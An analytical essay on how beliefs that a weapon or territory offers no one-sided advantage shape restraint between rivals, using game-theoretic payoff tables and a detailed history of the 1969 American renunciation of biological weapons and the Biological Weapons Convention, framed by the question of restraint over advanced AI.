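# When rivals believe a technology offers no one-sided advantage: biological weapons, missile defence, Antarctica and advanced AI

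## What a one-sided advantage is and how beliefs about it shape rivalry

Rival states usually compete for any weapon, defence or territory that might give one of them an edge, but they occasionally agree to leave one alone. Moral objections, cost and fear of retaliation explain part of this restraint. In some cases, officials had also concluded that their country would gain little from being the only one to have the weapon, defence or territory. Such conclusions are relevant to whether restraint can last, and to whether rival governments could ever hold back from advanced AI, meaning AI systems that match or exceed human experts across most intellectual work, including AI research.

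Much of the evidence comes from three Cold War agreements. Twelve states, including the United States and the Soviet Union, signed the Antarctic Treaty in 1959. It reserves the continent for peaceful purposes, bans military bases and nuclear explosions there, sets aside disputes over territorial claims and lets the parties inspect one another's stations. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, bans its members from developing, producing or stockpiling germs and toxins as weapons. The United States had already renounced biological weapons in 1969. The convention has no inspection system. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, also of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit themselves to a small number of interceptors for shooting down incoming missiles. The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2002.

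Signing a treaty does not establish what the signatory believed. The article *The Purposes of Arms Control* distinguishes three aims in arms control negotiations (disarmament, stability and advantage over the other side) and argues that successful agreements have tended to serve several at once. Anyone looking for a shared belief behind a treaty therefore needs to specify which belief they are looking for.

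### Two quantities under one name

A one-sided, or unilateral, advantage is what a state gains over a rival by having a capability that the rival lacks. This is a comparison between two states, but a government deciding whether to build something also has to make two comparisons between situations it might face.

A state's gain from sole possession is how much better off it is if it alone has the capability than if neither side does. This gain is a reason to acquire the capability when the rival holds back. A state's loss from the rival's sole possession is how much worse off it is if only the rival has the capability than if both do, and this loss is a reason to acquire the capability when the rival is acquiring it too. People often confuse the two and assume that any weapon a state would fear a rival having must be worth having itself.

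*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) describes a dispute over how much the United States would lose if the Soviet Union built the hydrogen bomb first. Opponents of a crash programme to build the bomb thought the American margin of safety was so wide that even a Soviet lead would not endanger the country. Advocates thought catastrophe was almost certain if the Soviet Union got there first. An official could have taken either side without any view on what an American monopoly would be worth.

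Jervis also reproduces a 1903 British army memorandum by W. G. Nicholson on whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. Nicholson set out three outcomes. If only Britain built, it would gain a considerable defensive advantage at considerable cost. If only Russia built, it would gain an offensive advantage. If both built, the advantages would cancel, and Britain would have spent a good deal of money for no change in its position. He concluded that the balance favoured building. As Jervis points out, Nicholson never mentioned the possibility that neither side would build, and this omission biased the whole analysis. Nicholson used the situation without either railway as a baseline for judging the third outcome, but he never considered that British policy might try to preserve it.

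### One rivalry in three versions

Suppose two states must each decide, without seeing the other's choice, whether to pursue a capability or hold back. Each of the four possible outcomes is given a number for how well off one government expects to be, with higher numbers being better. The rival faces the same numbers with the roles swapped. The numbers are estimates, and a mistaken estimate affects a decision just as a correct one does.

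| Version | Both restrain | I alone pursue | Rival alone pursues | Both pursue | Gain from sole possession | Loss from rival's sole possession |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 4 − 3 = 1 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| Assurance game | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 − 3 = −1 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| Restraint always best | 3 | 2 | 1.5 | 1 | 2 − 3 = −1 | 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 |

With payoffs of 3, 4, 0 and 1, pursuit is the better choice whatever the rival does. If the rival holds back, pursuit brings 4 rather than 3; if the rival pursues, it brings 1 rather than 0. Both sides therefore pursue and get 1 each, though both would have preferred the 3 that joint restraint offers. This is the prisoner's dilemma. According to *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2006), a review of a book by the political scientist Andrew Kydd, analysts of world politics usually start from it. They then have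 to explain cooperation by adding something from outside, such as repeated dealings, institutions or the leadership of a dominant power.

The assurance game differs only in the payoff for having the capability alone, which is now 2 instead of 4. Even a government certain of getting a monopoly would therefore prefer that neither side had the capability. Jervis uses an older name, the stag hunt, from a story by Rousseau. A group of hunters can trap a stag if all stay at their posts, and each prefers stag to rabbit, but a hunter who expects another to chase a rabbit does best to chase one too. The hunt can therefore fail even though every hunter would stay if he expected the others to stay.

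How much confidence does restraint require? Let *p* be the chance, as one government sees it, that the rival will restrain itself. The expected results are:

- restraint: 3*p* + 0(1 − *p*) = 3*p*
- pursuit: 2*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + *p*

Restraint is better when 3*p* > 1 + *p*, which simplifies to *p* > 1/2. At 60 per cent confidence the government holds back, and at 40 per cent it builds something it would prefer nobody had.

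The threshold of one-half depends on the numbers in the table. If G is the gain from sole possession and L is the loss from the rival's sole possession, with G negative and L positive, restraint is better when *p* > L/(L − G). If being the only side without the capability is worth −2 instead of 0, the loss becomes 3 and the government needs to be more than three-quarters sure that its rival will show restraint. If instead sole possession is worth 1 rather than 2, the gain becomes −2 and the threshold falls to one-third. Two governments can therefore agree that a monopoly would be worthless and still differ over whether to trust a treaty, because they differ about how much they would lose if only the rival had the capability.

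Suppose a government values joint restraint at 3, pursuing alone at 2, restraining alone at 1.5 and joint pursuit at 1. Restraint is then the better choice whatever the rival does, because it yields 3 rather than 2 if the rival restrains and 1.5 rather than 1 if the rival pursues. The decision therefore no longer depends on how confident the government is that the rival will restrain. The government still cares what the rival does, since the rival's pursuit halves its payoff from 3 to 1.5, but it no longer thinks that matching the rival would help.

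The remaining combination of signs is a positive gain with a negative loss, as in 3, 4, 1, 0. Jervis calls this game by its usual name, Chicken. Each side would like to be the sole holder, but joint pursuit is the worst outcome, so a government convinced that its rival will go ahead does best to give way. Each side therefore has a reason to commit first, so that the other backs down. If two governments are persuaded that a race would be a disaster but still want to be the sole holder, each may try to force the other to back down instead of reaching an agreement.

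These tables leave out partial programmes, third states, disagreements within governments, and the years between starting and finishing a programme. *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation* argues that the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt are usually inadequate models of international conflict, and that the problem needing better models is how to enforce agreements when no authority stands above the parties. This is a fair objection to using the tables as forecasts, but they still work well for separating claims that officials tend to make together.

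### The security dilemma and relative gains

States with no aggressive aims can still face a large loss. Jervis explains this through the security dilemma, in which many of the means a state uses to make itself safer make other states less safe. Before the First World War, Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but a navy of that size could also raid coasts, cut off trade and isolate colonies. When Germany built a powerful fleet, the British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, protested that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, while no naval victory could bring Britain nearer to Berlin. Jervis agrees that the German fleet was a weapon against Britain, but adds that Grey's countrymen often overlooked how vulnerable German trade and colonies already were to the Royal Navy.

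The dilemma is worse when leaders do not see it. A government sure of its own peaceful intentions tends to assume that its rival is sure of them too, so it takes the rival's alarm as proof of bad intent. In 1949 the American secretary of state, Dean Acheson, told the Senate that any nation objecting to the new NATO treaty should recall the biblical line "The guilty flee when no man pursueth."

Jervis thinks the payoff for being exploited drives the dilemma more strongly than the other three. A state that can survive being cheated can wait and see. After the Napoleonic Wars Britain, an island with stable politics, could let an aggressor show itself before responding, whereas Austria, with strong powers on every side, would by then have been in grave danger. Anything that raises the exploited side's payoff in the table from 0 towards 1 makes restraint easier, even if nobody changes their mind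 about the value of a monopoly.

A government concerned with relative gains looks at the gap between its own payoff and its rival's. Realists, who hold that states compete permanently for security, argue that states often forgo cooperation that would benefit everyone because they fear others will gain more. *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal, 1993) summarises this claim. In the assurance game, the sole holder gets 2 and its rival gets 0. The holder would get 3 under joint restraint, but a government that cares enough about being ahead will choose to be the sole holder because that puts it two points ahead.

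If a government subtracts from its own payoff a fraction *k* of its rival's, joint restraint is worth 3 − 3*k*. Sole possession is still worth 2, because the rival's payoff is zero, so it becomes better than joint restraint when *k* exceeds one-third. At *k* = 1/2 the four payoffs are 1.5, 2, −1 and 0.5, an ordinary prisoner's dilemma. The thresholds are higher for the version in which restraint is always best. It becomes an assurance game when *k* exceeds one-half and a prisoner's dilemma when *k* exceeds two-thirds.

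This fits Snidal (1991), *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, which found that relative gains impede cooperation between two rivals, but matter much less if the situation was not already a prisoner's dilemma, and less still with more than two competitors. Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, attributes concern about relative gains to the constraints states face rather than to a fixed preference. On that view, the size of *k* depends on what a rival could do with its lead. Grieco objected in 1993 that Snidal's assumptions avoid the realist argument and that Powell's model leaves out other sources of sensitivity to relative gains. The dispute matters for reading historical evidence, because an official who wrote that a weapon would leave the country no better off may still have believed that it would leave the rival further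 behind.

### Four grounds for thinking sole possession worth little

The simplest reason to believe that a technology offers no one-sided advantage is that it is of little use. Jervis gives two reasons why exploiting a rival may bring small rewards. A military edge may not produce political gains, such as territory, or the gains may themselves be unattractive, as with land that has no raw materials and would be expensive to garrison. If a capability is useless to everybody, a state gains little from being the only one to have it and loses little if only its rival does, so restraint is best whatever the rival does. But a capability may be useless to one state only because that state already has something better, while a poorer rival would find it a bargain. American officials judged that biological weapons would add little to their own arsenal, but that did not settle whether the weapons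 would be useful to other states.

An advantage can also be real but short-lived. An offset is a rival's countermeasure that cancels the advantage, and officials usually judge it by its cost relative to that advantage. If a rival can defeat a dollar's worth of missile defence with ten cents' worth of extra missiles, the defence is a poor purchase, and American opponents of ABM systems argued along these lines. Believing that a cheap offset exists makes pursuing a technology alone less attractive, since the holder pays for something that soon stops working. It also makes holding back more attractive, because the side that did not build can respond for less than it would cost to copy the technology. However, cost ratios change. Countermeasures also take time, so a government that expects to exploit its lead before the offset arrives has little reason to care how cheap the offset will be.

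Backfire is harm that a capability does to its own holder, either because it escapes control or because the holder's enemies steal or copy it. Its effect on the loss depends on where the harm falls. If an accident hurts only the country in which it happens, a rival's dangerous programme mostly endangers the rival. If accidents cross borders, the rival's programme endangers both countries, and a second programme adds to the danger. The government then has good reason to want the rival to stop, but matching the rival is a bad response.

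The remaining belief is about denial value, the worth of keeping something out of a rival's hands rather than holding it oneself. A government may have no use for territory in Antarctica but still fear a rival building bases there, which was part of the American view. The gain from holding the territory is nil or negative, while the loss if the rival holds it may be large, so the assurance game applies with a high threshold, like the three-quarters worked out above. An agreement that reliably keeps both sides out gives such a government everything it wanted, but if the rival cheats while the government complies, the result is the outcome it feared most. Denial therefore depends heavily on verification, which is checking that the other side is keeping the agreement.

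### Restraint with other causes

A government that rejects a weapon out of moral revulsion may still think it highly effective. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, separate the two considerations by weighing a weapon's military value against its "perceived horribleness", and they give military value more weight. Horribleness in their sense covers cruel wounds and indiscriminate killing, but also weapons that make crises unstable or upset the social order. Fear of those last two effects is at least partly self-interest and close to fear of backfire. Moral and military reasons can also be hard to tell apart in practice. One of their examples is a bullet that leaves glass in the body, which causes suffering that surgeons cannot easily relieve but makes the bullet no better at disabling a soldier. A state's conduct would not show whether it gave up such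 a bullet out of decency or because the glass had no military use.

Deterrence restrains states by threatening punishment. Scharre and Lamberth argue that fear of enemy reprisal restrains armies in the heat of war, but international disapproval does not. A deterred state may still value its weapon and keep a full stockpile, but it refrains from using it. An offset removes the weapon's advantage, whereas a reprisal leaves the advantage in place and punishes the state for using it. Repeated interaction can have a similar effect in peacetime. A state in a prisoner's dilemma may hold back this year because it expects its rival to respond in kind next year, even though its view of what it could gain has not changed.

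Some states abstain from a technology they could not have built anyway. Their inability is enough to explain the abstention, whatever they believe about the technology's advantages, though their leaders may well describe it as a choice.

These explanations differ on what would end the restraint. News that a weapon worked far better than anyone had thought would undermine a judgement that it was useless, but would not lessen moral revulsion. If the rival disarmed, a deterred state would be freer to act, while a state that saw no gain in sole possession would have even less reason to build. A technical breakthrough would matter most to a state that had lacked only the means. Historians can rarely observe how a state responds to such changes, but officials sometimes wrote down what would change their minds.

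### Beliefs about the rival's beliefs

In the assurance game, each side's decision depends on *p*, the chance that its rival restrains itself, and the rival's conduct depends on what the rival believes. Second-order beliefs, which are one side's beliefs about the other side's beliefs, can wreck an agreement that both governments sincerely want.

Suppose that two governments each hold the payoffs 3, 2, 0, 1, but neither knows the other's view. The first puts the chance that the second shares its view at 70 per cent. If the second does not share it, the second is in a prisoner's dilemma and will pursue the technology regardless. If it does, it will restrain itself only if it trusts the first government enough, and the first puts the chance of that at 70 per cent as well. The chance of restraint is therefore 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, which is below the threshold of one-half needed to justify restraint,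 even though the chance of a shared view is above it. The first government goes ahead, the second reasons in the same way, and each gets 1 instead of the 3 they both wanted.

Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, studied how a modest initial fear could grow through such a "multiplier", as each person fears what the other fears, and asked whether this could happen to two fully rational players. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2024), in *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding*, analyse a model with the same structure. Each state is either "normal", with the preferences of an assurance game, or "bad", which means it always takes the aggressive action. Peace is possible only if neither side's suspicion that the other is bad exceeds a cutoff. For the payoffs 3, 2, 0, 1, the cutoff is one-half, the same as before.

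They find that peace requires trust on both sides. If everybody knows that one state is normal but its rival is deeply suspect, the trusted state arms out of suspicion. The rival foresees this and arms too, even if it is also normal. Mutual trust above the threshold makes peace possible but does not guarantee it. When the two sides choose simultaneously, an outcome in which both arm is always self-sustaining, because a state that expects its rival to arm does best to arm as well.

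A government needs less confidence in its rival if it moves first and the rival can see its choice. If it restrains itself, a normal rival does the same and the government gets a payoff of 3, while a bad rival leaves it with 0. If it pursues the technology, the rival does too and it gets 1. Restraint is therefore better when 3*p* > 1, where *p* is the chance that the rival is normal, so *p* must exceed one-third, rather than the one-half required when both sides choose simultaneously. The benefit of moving first shrinks if the rival might mistake restraint for pursuit. If this happens with probability *m*, and the rival answers apparent pursuit in kind, the condition becomes *p* > 1/(3(1 − *m*)), and the threshold is back to one-half when *m* reaches one-third. Acemoglu and Wolitzky assume for simplicity that nobody ever mistakes pursuit for restraint, but that mistake is the main concern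 with a weapon that a state can make in secret.

Acemoglu and Wolitzky use "misunderstanding" only for uncertainty about how the adversary has interpreted one's past actions, or how much it now trusts. They cite Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan as Speaker of the US House of Representatives, which most Americans saw as consistent with the status quo but China saw as a significant escalation. When such encounters recur, two normal states in their model eventually learn to trust each other if each knows how the other has interpreted its actions. Otherwise, a single misreading can start a conflict that never ends, because neither side can tell whether the other is being hostile in response to an action it misread.

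Telling a rival that one sees no advantage in the weapon is a weak remedy. Jervis advises a state that wants cooperation to understate what it would gain by exploiting the other side, and a state planning to cheat would do the same. Inspection works better because each government can check what the other does without having to guess what it thinks. Dividing a bargain into small steps also helps, since each step exposes the parties to only a small loss. But neither method binds future leaders. Jervis notes that leaders who are content with the status quo cannot commit their successors to that view, so a government considering permanent renunciation has to estimate *p* for people who are not yet in office.

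## A weapon judged of little use to its owner: the American renunciation of biological weapons

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, dispose of its stocks and limit its research to defence. He did not ask the Soviet Union to do the same. The decision followed a secret review of about six months. Papers from the review show that officials judged the weapons' value by considering what the United States could do with them and whether it would need them if the Soviet Union had them.

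The American programme began in 1942. The biological weapons specialist Jonathan Tucker attributes its survival after the war to bureaucratic momentum and fear of covert attack. His account appears in *Biological warfare* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2000), a review of a history by the science writer Ed Regis. By the late 1960s the armed forces held lethal agents, incapacitating agents meant to make people ill without killing them, and agents for destroying crops. Policy on their use was muddled. The United States had renounced the first use of lethal agents but reserved the right to use incapacitating and anti-crop agents first if the president approved.

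### The review of 1969

Melvin Laird, the secretary of defense, asked for the review on 30 April 1969 in a memorandum to Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser. Laird expected criticism of the chemical and biological programmes to grow, according to Wampler's *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* (2001). On the same day, the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that biological weapons were too unpredictable to be useful to a country with nuclear weapons. Kissinger ordered the study on 28 May, in National Security Study Memorandum 59 (NSSM 59). He wanted to know what threat foreign programmes posed, what the American weapons were for, and whether the Senate should ratify the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which bans the use of chemical and biological weapons in war. The United States had signed the protocol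 but never ratified it.

The President's Science Advisory Committee produced an influential assessment of biological weapons, summarised in *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust* (Bidgood and Revill, 2026), a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR). The committee accepted that biological weapons could be potent and were cheap compared with chemical ones. But it judged that they acted more slowly, were less reliable in the field, had less predictable effects and deteriorated sooner in storage. It saw little use for them on the battlefield and limited value in deterrence or retaliation. It recommended ending production and stockpiling while keeping a defensive programme. Lee DuBridge, Nixon's science adviser, pressed these conclusions on Kissinger on 22 October. He added that Nixon, if he agreed, should publicise the decision widely because years of inconsistent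 policy had left the public incredulous.

Two papers from inside the Pentagon contradicted each other. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, wanted to keep the biological programme and expand the chemical one. The Office of Systems Analysis, whose analysts worked for Laird, largely agreed with the science advisers and wanted to keep only the research needed for defences such as protective equipment. Laird withdrew the Chiefs' paper. The Pentagon's contribution was late in any case, so Kissinger had to extend the deadline for the whole study to 5 October.

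A review group of senior officials discussed the study for 90 minutes on 30 October, according to the list of documents in the State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*. For that meeting, the National Security Council staff had reduced the biological question to four options: keep a full capability, only incapacitating agents, research for both attack and defence, or research for defence alone. Laird's office recommended the last option. According to the typed text, all other agencies agreed, but someone added "except JCS" by hand.

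The National Security Council met on 18 November. General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, argued for keeping the biological programme. DuBridge replied that the value of being able to retaliate with biological weapons was unclear. Laird wanted to end the biological programme but keep the chemical one. Wheeler did not press his case. Nixon sided with the majority and remarked on how important the public relations would be.

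The National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), or NSDM 35, turned the decision into orders a week later. The United States would renounce every method of biological warfare, lethal or not, and Laird would recommend how to dispose of the stocks. Research would be for defensive purposes, although scientists could still study the offensive side of an agent when designing a defence required it. The chemical programme would continue, to deter chemical attack and to retaliate if deterrence failed.

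This left toxins, poisons that living organisms produce but that chemists may also be able to synthesise. The Joint Chiefs wanted to keep all toxins, Laird wanted to keep only those made by chemists, and the State Department wanted to give them all up. Nixon took the State Department's position in February 1970. Meselson, who had written a paper on the question for Kissinger, later recalled in a Statecraft interview, *How to Ban Biological Weapons*, that Kissinger told him only one part of it had mattered to Nixon, a section on the president's authority and credibility. Its main point, which Meselson had borrowed from a newspaper editorial, was that a president who had renounced nerve gas could hardly accept a poison made by bacteria. Meselson gave the interview at 94, and he makes slips elsewhere in it, such as placing Ronald Reagan in the missile defence debate of the 1960s. If he is right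 about Kissinger's remark, Nixon extended the ban to toxins to avoid looking inconsistent, without any new judgement of their military value.

### The case against the weapons, and the Joint Chiefs' dissent

The basic military objection was that the weapons were slow and unpredictable. The National Security Council staff concluded that lethal agents had no clearly defined military use. Commanders could not be confident of confining the effects, even within a large target area, and the target population would take time to fall ill. *Talking Points Prepared for the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)*, written for the October meeting, predicted that the Chiefs would defend incapacitating agents as a flexible way to attack certain targets, such as the area around an amphibious landing. Delay matters less in such an operation because the attacker chooses the date.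 The staff partly agreed. Incapacitating agents might bring a significant advantage if the United States struck first, only the United States had them, and the enemy was unprepared, undefended and unable to escalate. The staff had "third world" forces in mind. They thought the advantage depended on a willingness to use the weapons first, and that keeping them would do serious political harm.

Officials also believed that nuclear weapons already did whatever a lethal biological arsenal could do, and that germs would add little to the destruction in an all-out war with the Soviet Union. The Chiefs replied that the Soviet Union was working on biological weapons and that the United States should be able to answer in kind without resorting to nuclear war. Mauroni (2014) similarly argues in *U.S. Chemical and Biological Warfare Policy* that chemical and biological weapons gave the superpowers a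 credible deterrent against each other's arsenals and a buffer between conventional and nuclear war.

This objection has some force, because a threat to answer a limited biological attack with nuclear weapons may not be believed. But it holds only if a biological reply would work, and the staff thought it would not. The United States might be unable to detect an attack or identify the attacker, and the enemy would have time to prepare its defences before the United States responded. Retaliation would probably achieve no military objective. In the staff's view, a covert attack could kill a large part of the American population, and the only remedies were public health measures and perhaps better warning devices.

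The staff reasoned differently about chemical weapons, which act quickly. If Soviet troops used gas in Europe, an American reply in kind would force them to fight in masks and heavy protective clothing too. The staff therefore saw some benefit in matching a Soviet chemical arsenal, although they doubted that a chemical war in Europe could be kept from becoming nuclear. They saw no comparable benefit in matching a Soviet biological arsenal. Their view of biological weapons corresponds to the version of the payoff tables where restraint is best whatever the rival does.

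The danger to the user featured most prominently in public. Nixon's statement warned of "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences", including global epidemics, which could reach the country that had started them. The Chiefs' position implied an answer, since they wanted lethal agents chiefly as a deterrent, and weapons that were never used would not cause an epidemic. But that answer works only if the weapons deter, and Kissinger's notes described the value of biological weapons for both deterrence and retaliation as doubtful.

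The remaining argument was about who else might acquire the weapons. Meselson first made it after visiting the army's biological weapons centre in 1963 as a summer consultant to the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. He asked the colonel showing him round why the United States made such weapons, and was told that they would be a cheaper strategic weapon than nuclear bombs. Meselson thought this was the best reason to stop making them. He told Statecraft that the United States was better off if strategic weapons were too expensive for anyone else to afford. He compared germ weapons to hydrogen bombs at a dollar apiece. Others made the same point by calling biological weapons the "poor man's atomic bomb".

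American intelligence supported the premise about cost. In 1964 the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) reported that any reasonably modern state, and many less developed ones, could acquire at least some chemical or biological capability with few obstacles. The Chiefs' case was about the Soviet Union, which already had nuclear weapons, so it did not address the fear that poor states would acquire a substitute for them. Meselson thought the Chiefs had a more general reason for resisting, which was that they disliked the precedent of giving up anything.

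Kissinger's notes also contained a reassurance for doubters. If the United States kept its research base and held its production plant in readiness, it could quickly make agents for offensive use again. On that view, renunciation carried little risk because the government could reverse it. The reassurance held for less than two years, until July 1971, when the United States began to destroy its stocks and convert the facilities to other purposes.

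### Useless, or useless to a nuclear power

Some of the arguments against the weapons conflict with what the American government already knew. During the 1960s the army had run large secret trials on land and at sea, exposing animals to clouds of infectious material. Tucker concludes that the trials had shown it was feasible to attack the populations of whole cities. He calls Nixon's stated reasons "demonstrably false". Agents had behaved fairly predictably under a wide range of conditions, and none of those in the arsenal spread from person to person, so they could not have started a global epidemic. Bidgood and Revill also report that the trials had made the government much more confident in the weapons' potential.

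Tucker finds it plausible that defence planners feared hostile poor countries would use biological weapons to counter the American nuclear arsenal. On this reading, Nixon renounced the weapons and the government called them useless partly to mislead those countries into thinking they were not worth the effort. If so, the government's public statement is poor evidence of what American officials believed.

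The secret papers are better evidence. The staff summary, classified top secret, also described the weapons as unreliable and hard to control, so it does not support the idea that the low opinion was invented for foreign audiences. But the staff wrote of effects that might spread beyond the target area, while Nixon spoke of global epidemics. The staff probably believed the weapons had military drawbacks, and the public message exaggerated them.

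The trials also did not resolve several of those drawbacks. Infecting caged monkeys downwind showed that an attack could make an undefended population ill, but not that it would stop an advancing army in time or succeed against troops with masks and vaccines. Bidgood and Revill note that an attack's value often depended on how well prepared the enemy was, which made it hard for the armed forces to write a doctrine for using the weapons.

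Two of the arguments for renunciation seem to contradict each other. One is that biological weapons are of little use, and the other is that they could give other countries a poor man's atomic bomb. Both can be true, even if the weapons work equally well for everyone, because their value depends on what other weapons the owner has. A state with thousands of nuclear warheads already has a faster and more reliable way to destroy cities, so biological weapons add very little. But they might give a state without nuclear weapons its only means of threatening a superpower.

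American officials could therefore want the weapon to disappear even if it worked, because its spread would erode the superiority over poorer states that the United States already had through its expensive nuclear forces. A poorer government might have accepted every technical finding in the American review and still wanted the weapon.

The exception for incapacitating agents shows the same thing from the American side. The staff acknowledged that the United States would have had a one-sided advantage over an unprepared army in a poor country. It would have had almost none over the Soviet Union. Washington judged the weapons to be of little use against its main rival and decided that the smaller opportunities elsewhere were not worth the political damage.

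### Vietnam, the chemical arsenal and a programme with few friends

Nixon had other reasons to act. In 1969 the United States faced intense criticism for using tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam. The Soviet Union denounced this as a crime, and non-aligned states were promoting a United Nations resolution stating that the Geneva Protocol forbade it. At home, about 5,000 scientists had signed a petition opposing the use of herbicides and calling for a policy review. In 1968 a nerve gas test in Utah had gone wrong and killed some 3,000 sheep, and the public had since learned that the army was dumping old chemical munitions at sea.

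Almost all of these scandals involved chemicals. If public revulsion had determined which weapon to give up, chemical weapons would have been the obvious candidate, yet NSDM 35 preserved them. It also excluded tear gas and herbicides from the renunciation. Public pressure explains why the government reviewed its policy in 1969 after neglecting the subject for years, but the staff's distinction between useful and useless retaliation explains why it treated the two programmes so differently.

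The contrast was also politically convenient. Laird worried that opponents of biological warfare would turn against chemical warfare too, and in August 1969 he told his staff to stop using the joint term "chemical and biological warfare". The first order in NSDM 35 abolished the term throughout the government. Tucker suggests that Nixon may have used the renunciation to deflect criticism over Vietnam while keeping the option to modernise the chemical arsenal, which the Pentagon considered more important. This motive is compatible with a sincere belief that biological weapons had little value, since a government offering its critics a concession will naturally pick the thing it values least.

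Few people in the armed forces fought for the programme. Bidgood and Revill quote a historian as saying that military men "generally did not feel comfortable with these weapons", and they describe the inventory of agents and delivery systems as limited. Wheeler's brief resistance on 18 November is consistent with this. The Chiefs opposed losing an option, but they did not defend biological weapons the way they defended chemical ones. Money was not a strong motive either way, since the staff listed low cost among the weapons' characteristics.

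Nixon seems to have cared mainly about the credit. The day after the announcement, he had Kissinger tell the White House staff that Lyndon Johnson could not have achieved it. Wampler points out that neither Nixon nor Kissinger mentioned the decision in his memoirs, and declassified documents suggest that Nixon was privately dismissive of the treaty that followed. His indifference makes it unlikely that he acted from moral conviction. It is consistent with what most of his advisers had told him, which was that he could make a popular gesture while giving up almost nothing of military value.

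### A treaty without inspectors

Washington does not appear to have sounded out Moscow before the announcement, and it knew little about the Soviet programme. The National Security Council staff described intelligence on biological weapons as necessarily very limited and the threat as "unclear, undefined and undetectable". The Council ordered the CIA to keep watching foreign programmes and went ahead with the renunciation. Its staff had concluded that American biological weapons would not help against Soviet ones, so learning more about the Soviet programme would not have changed the decision. In an assurance game, such uncertainty about a rival would have been a good reason to keep the weapons.

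This thinking carried over into the treaty. Britain had proposed in 1968 that negotiators deal with biological weapons before chemical ones, and in 1969 it offered a draft convention. Kissinger's staff saw that the United States could support the British draft only by limiting itself to defensive research. They listed verification as a consideration in deciding whether to back the draft, not as a condition of giving up the weapons. The Soviet Union at first insisted on a single treaty covering both chemical and biological weapons. American diplomats noticed signs of a change in August 1970, and in early 1971 Moscow submitted its own draft covering only biological weapons. On 5 August 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical texts of what became the Biological Weapons Convention.

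The convention's lack of inspection hurt the United States less than it would have in a treaty on nuclear missiles. The United States had already given up biological weapons, so it would gain if Moscow kept its promise to do the same. By the reasoning of 1969, a Soviet violation would create no new military need. American negotiators therefore had little reason to hold up the treaty to secure inspections.

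According to Bidgood and Revill, the superpowers rushed the negotiations, weakened the British draft considerably and seem to have treated the convention as a stepping stone to agreements on nuclear arms and missile defence. Inspection would also have been difficult. Cross and Carus (2025), in *Is a biological weapons arms race on the horizon?*, describe weapons research as almost indistinguishable from legitimate civilian science.

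The weakness in the American position was that a Soviet programme could still leave the United States worse off. The Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme after signing the convention, which gave other members no routine means of finding out. Regis considered Nixon's decision naive for this reason and called it one of the grandest failures in recent political history. Tucker thinks this too harsh, and argues that many more states would have sought biological weapons if the United States had kept its own. His claim is hard to test. By Cross and Carus's count, the number of states with offensive programmes peaked at ten in the late 1970s, several years after the convention opened for signature, which is evidence against any quick effect.

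Without inspections, the United States also found it harder to prove its own restraint. It publicised the destruction of its stocks, published material on its research and invited the Soviet health minister to visit a converted facility. The director of a Russian research institute later said that the Soviet military would not have believed American assurances whatever the United States did to prove them. The Soviets had some real grounds for suspicion. NSDM 35 allowed research into offensive aspects of agents for defensive purposes, and an outsider would have struggled to tell this from preparation for attack. In 1975 a Senate investigation revealed that the CIA had kept a small stock of agents and toxins in violation of Nixon's order. Wampler suggests that such discoveries fed Soviet suspicions that the American programme had never ended.

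Later attempts to add inspection failed. Negotiators worked on a protocol to the convention until July 2001, when the George W. Bush administration decided not to sign. It doubted that inspectors could verify compliance and worried about exposing defensive research and commercial secrets. Meselson blames the American drug manufacturers' association for assuming that factory visits would harm the industry. He told Statecraft that Roy Vagelos, a former head of the drug company Merck, said he would have welcomed such visits, because a company's valuable secrets are in its research laboratories. That distinction would have made factory visits easier to accept, but it also suggests that companies would have resisted inspection of the laboratories, where much of the ambiguous work takes place.

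### How the judgement has held up

Cross and Carus think the low opinion of biological weapons was broadly correct and that most governments have shared it. They count only about two dozen countries with organised programmes since 1900. Most programmes employed fewer than 100 people and never produced an effective weapon. Only Japan used biological weapons on a large scale, against China in the Second World War. Cross and Carus argue that if the weapons had been useful, some of the states that explored them would have used them in later wars.

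They also reject the view that a taboo is the main cause of restraint. They argue that states readily sign agreements banning weapons that seem useless, particularly when signing brings diplomatic credit, so much of the norm's strength comes from the weapons being of little use. They add that the norm has been increasingly challenged in recent years without a matching rise in the number of programmes. Tucker disagrees, believing that an old and widespread aversion to poison and disease has played a key part in keeping states from using the weapons.

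The record does not settle this dispute, because governments that feared retaliation or found the weapons repugnant might have avoided using them even if they were useful. Cross and Carus acknowledge that covert use may have escaped notice. They also observe that almost every state with a programme has hidden it for fear of the political cost, which shows that the norm has some influence of its own. Their case is strongest for open warfare between armies. They accept that some leaders value poisons for assassination and that a state might secretly attack an enemy's crops or livestock, so their claim, like the American one of 1969, depends on the user and the purpose.

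Cross and Carus see little reason to expect that advances in biology and related fields, including artificial intelligence, will set off a biological arms race. New techniques may change what is possible, but a government still needs a reason to want the result. They warn that such reasons can change with a new leader, threat or strategy. They also find that several past programmes began because influential scientists promoted them, and that the military purpose came later. A forecast based only on a weapon's usefulness could therefore miss a new programme. The United States government stated in April 2025 that Russia and North Korea had offensive programmes, and reported concerns about Iran and China.

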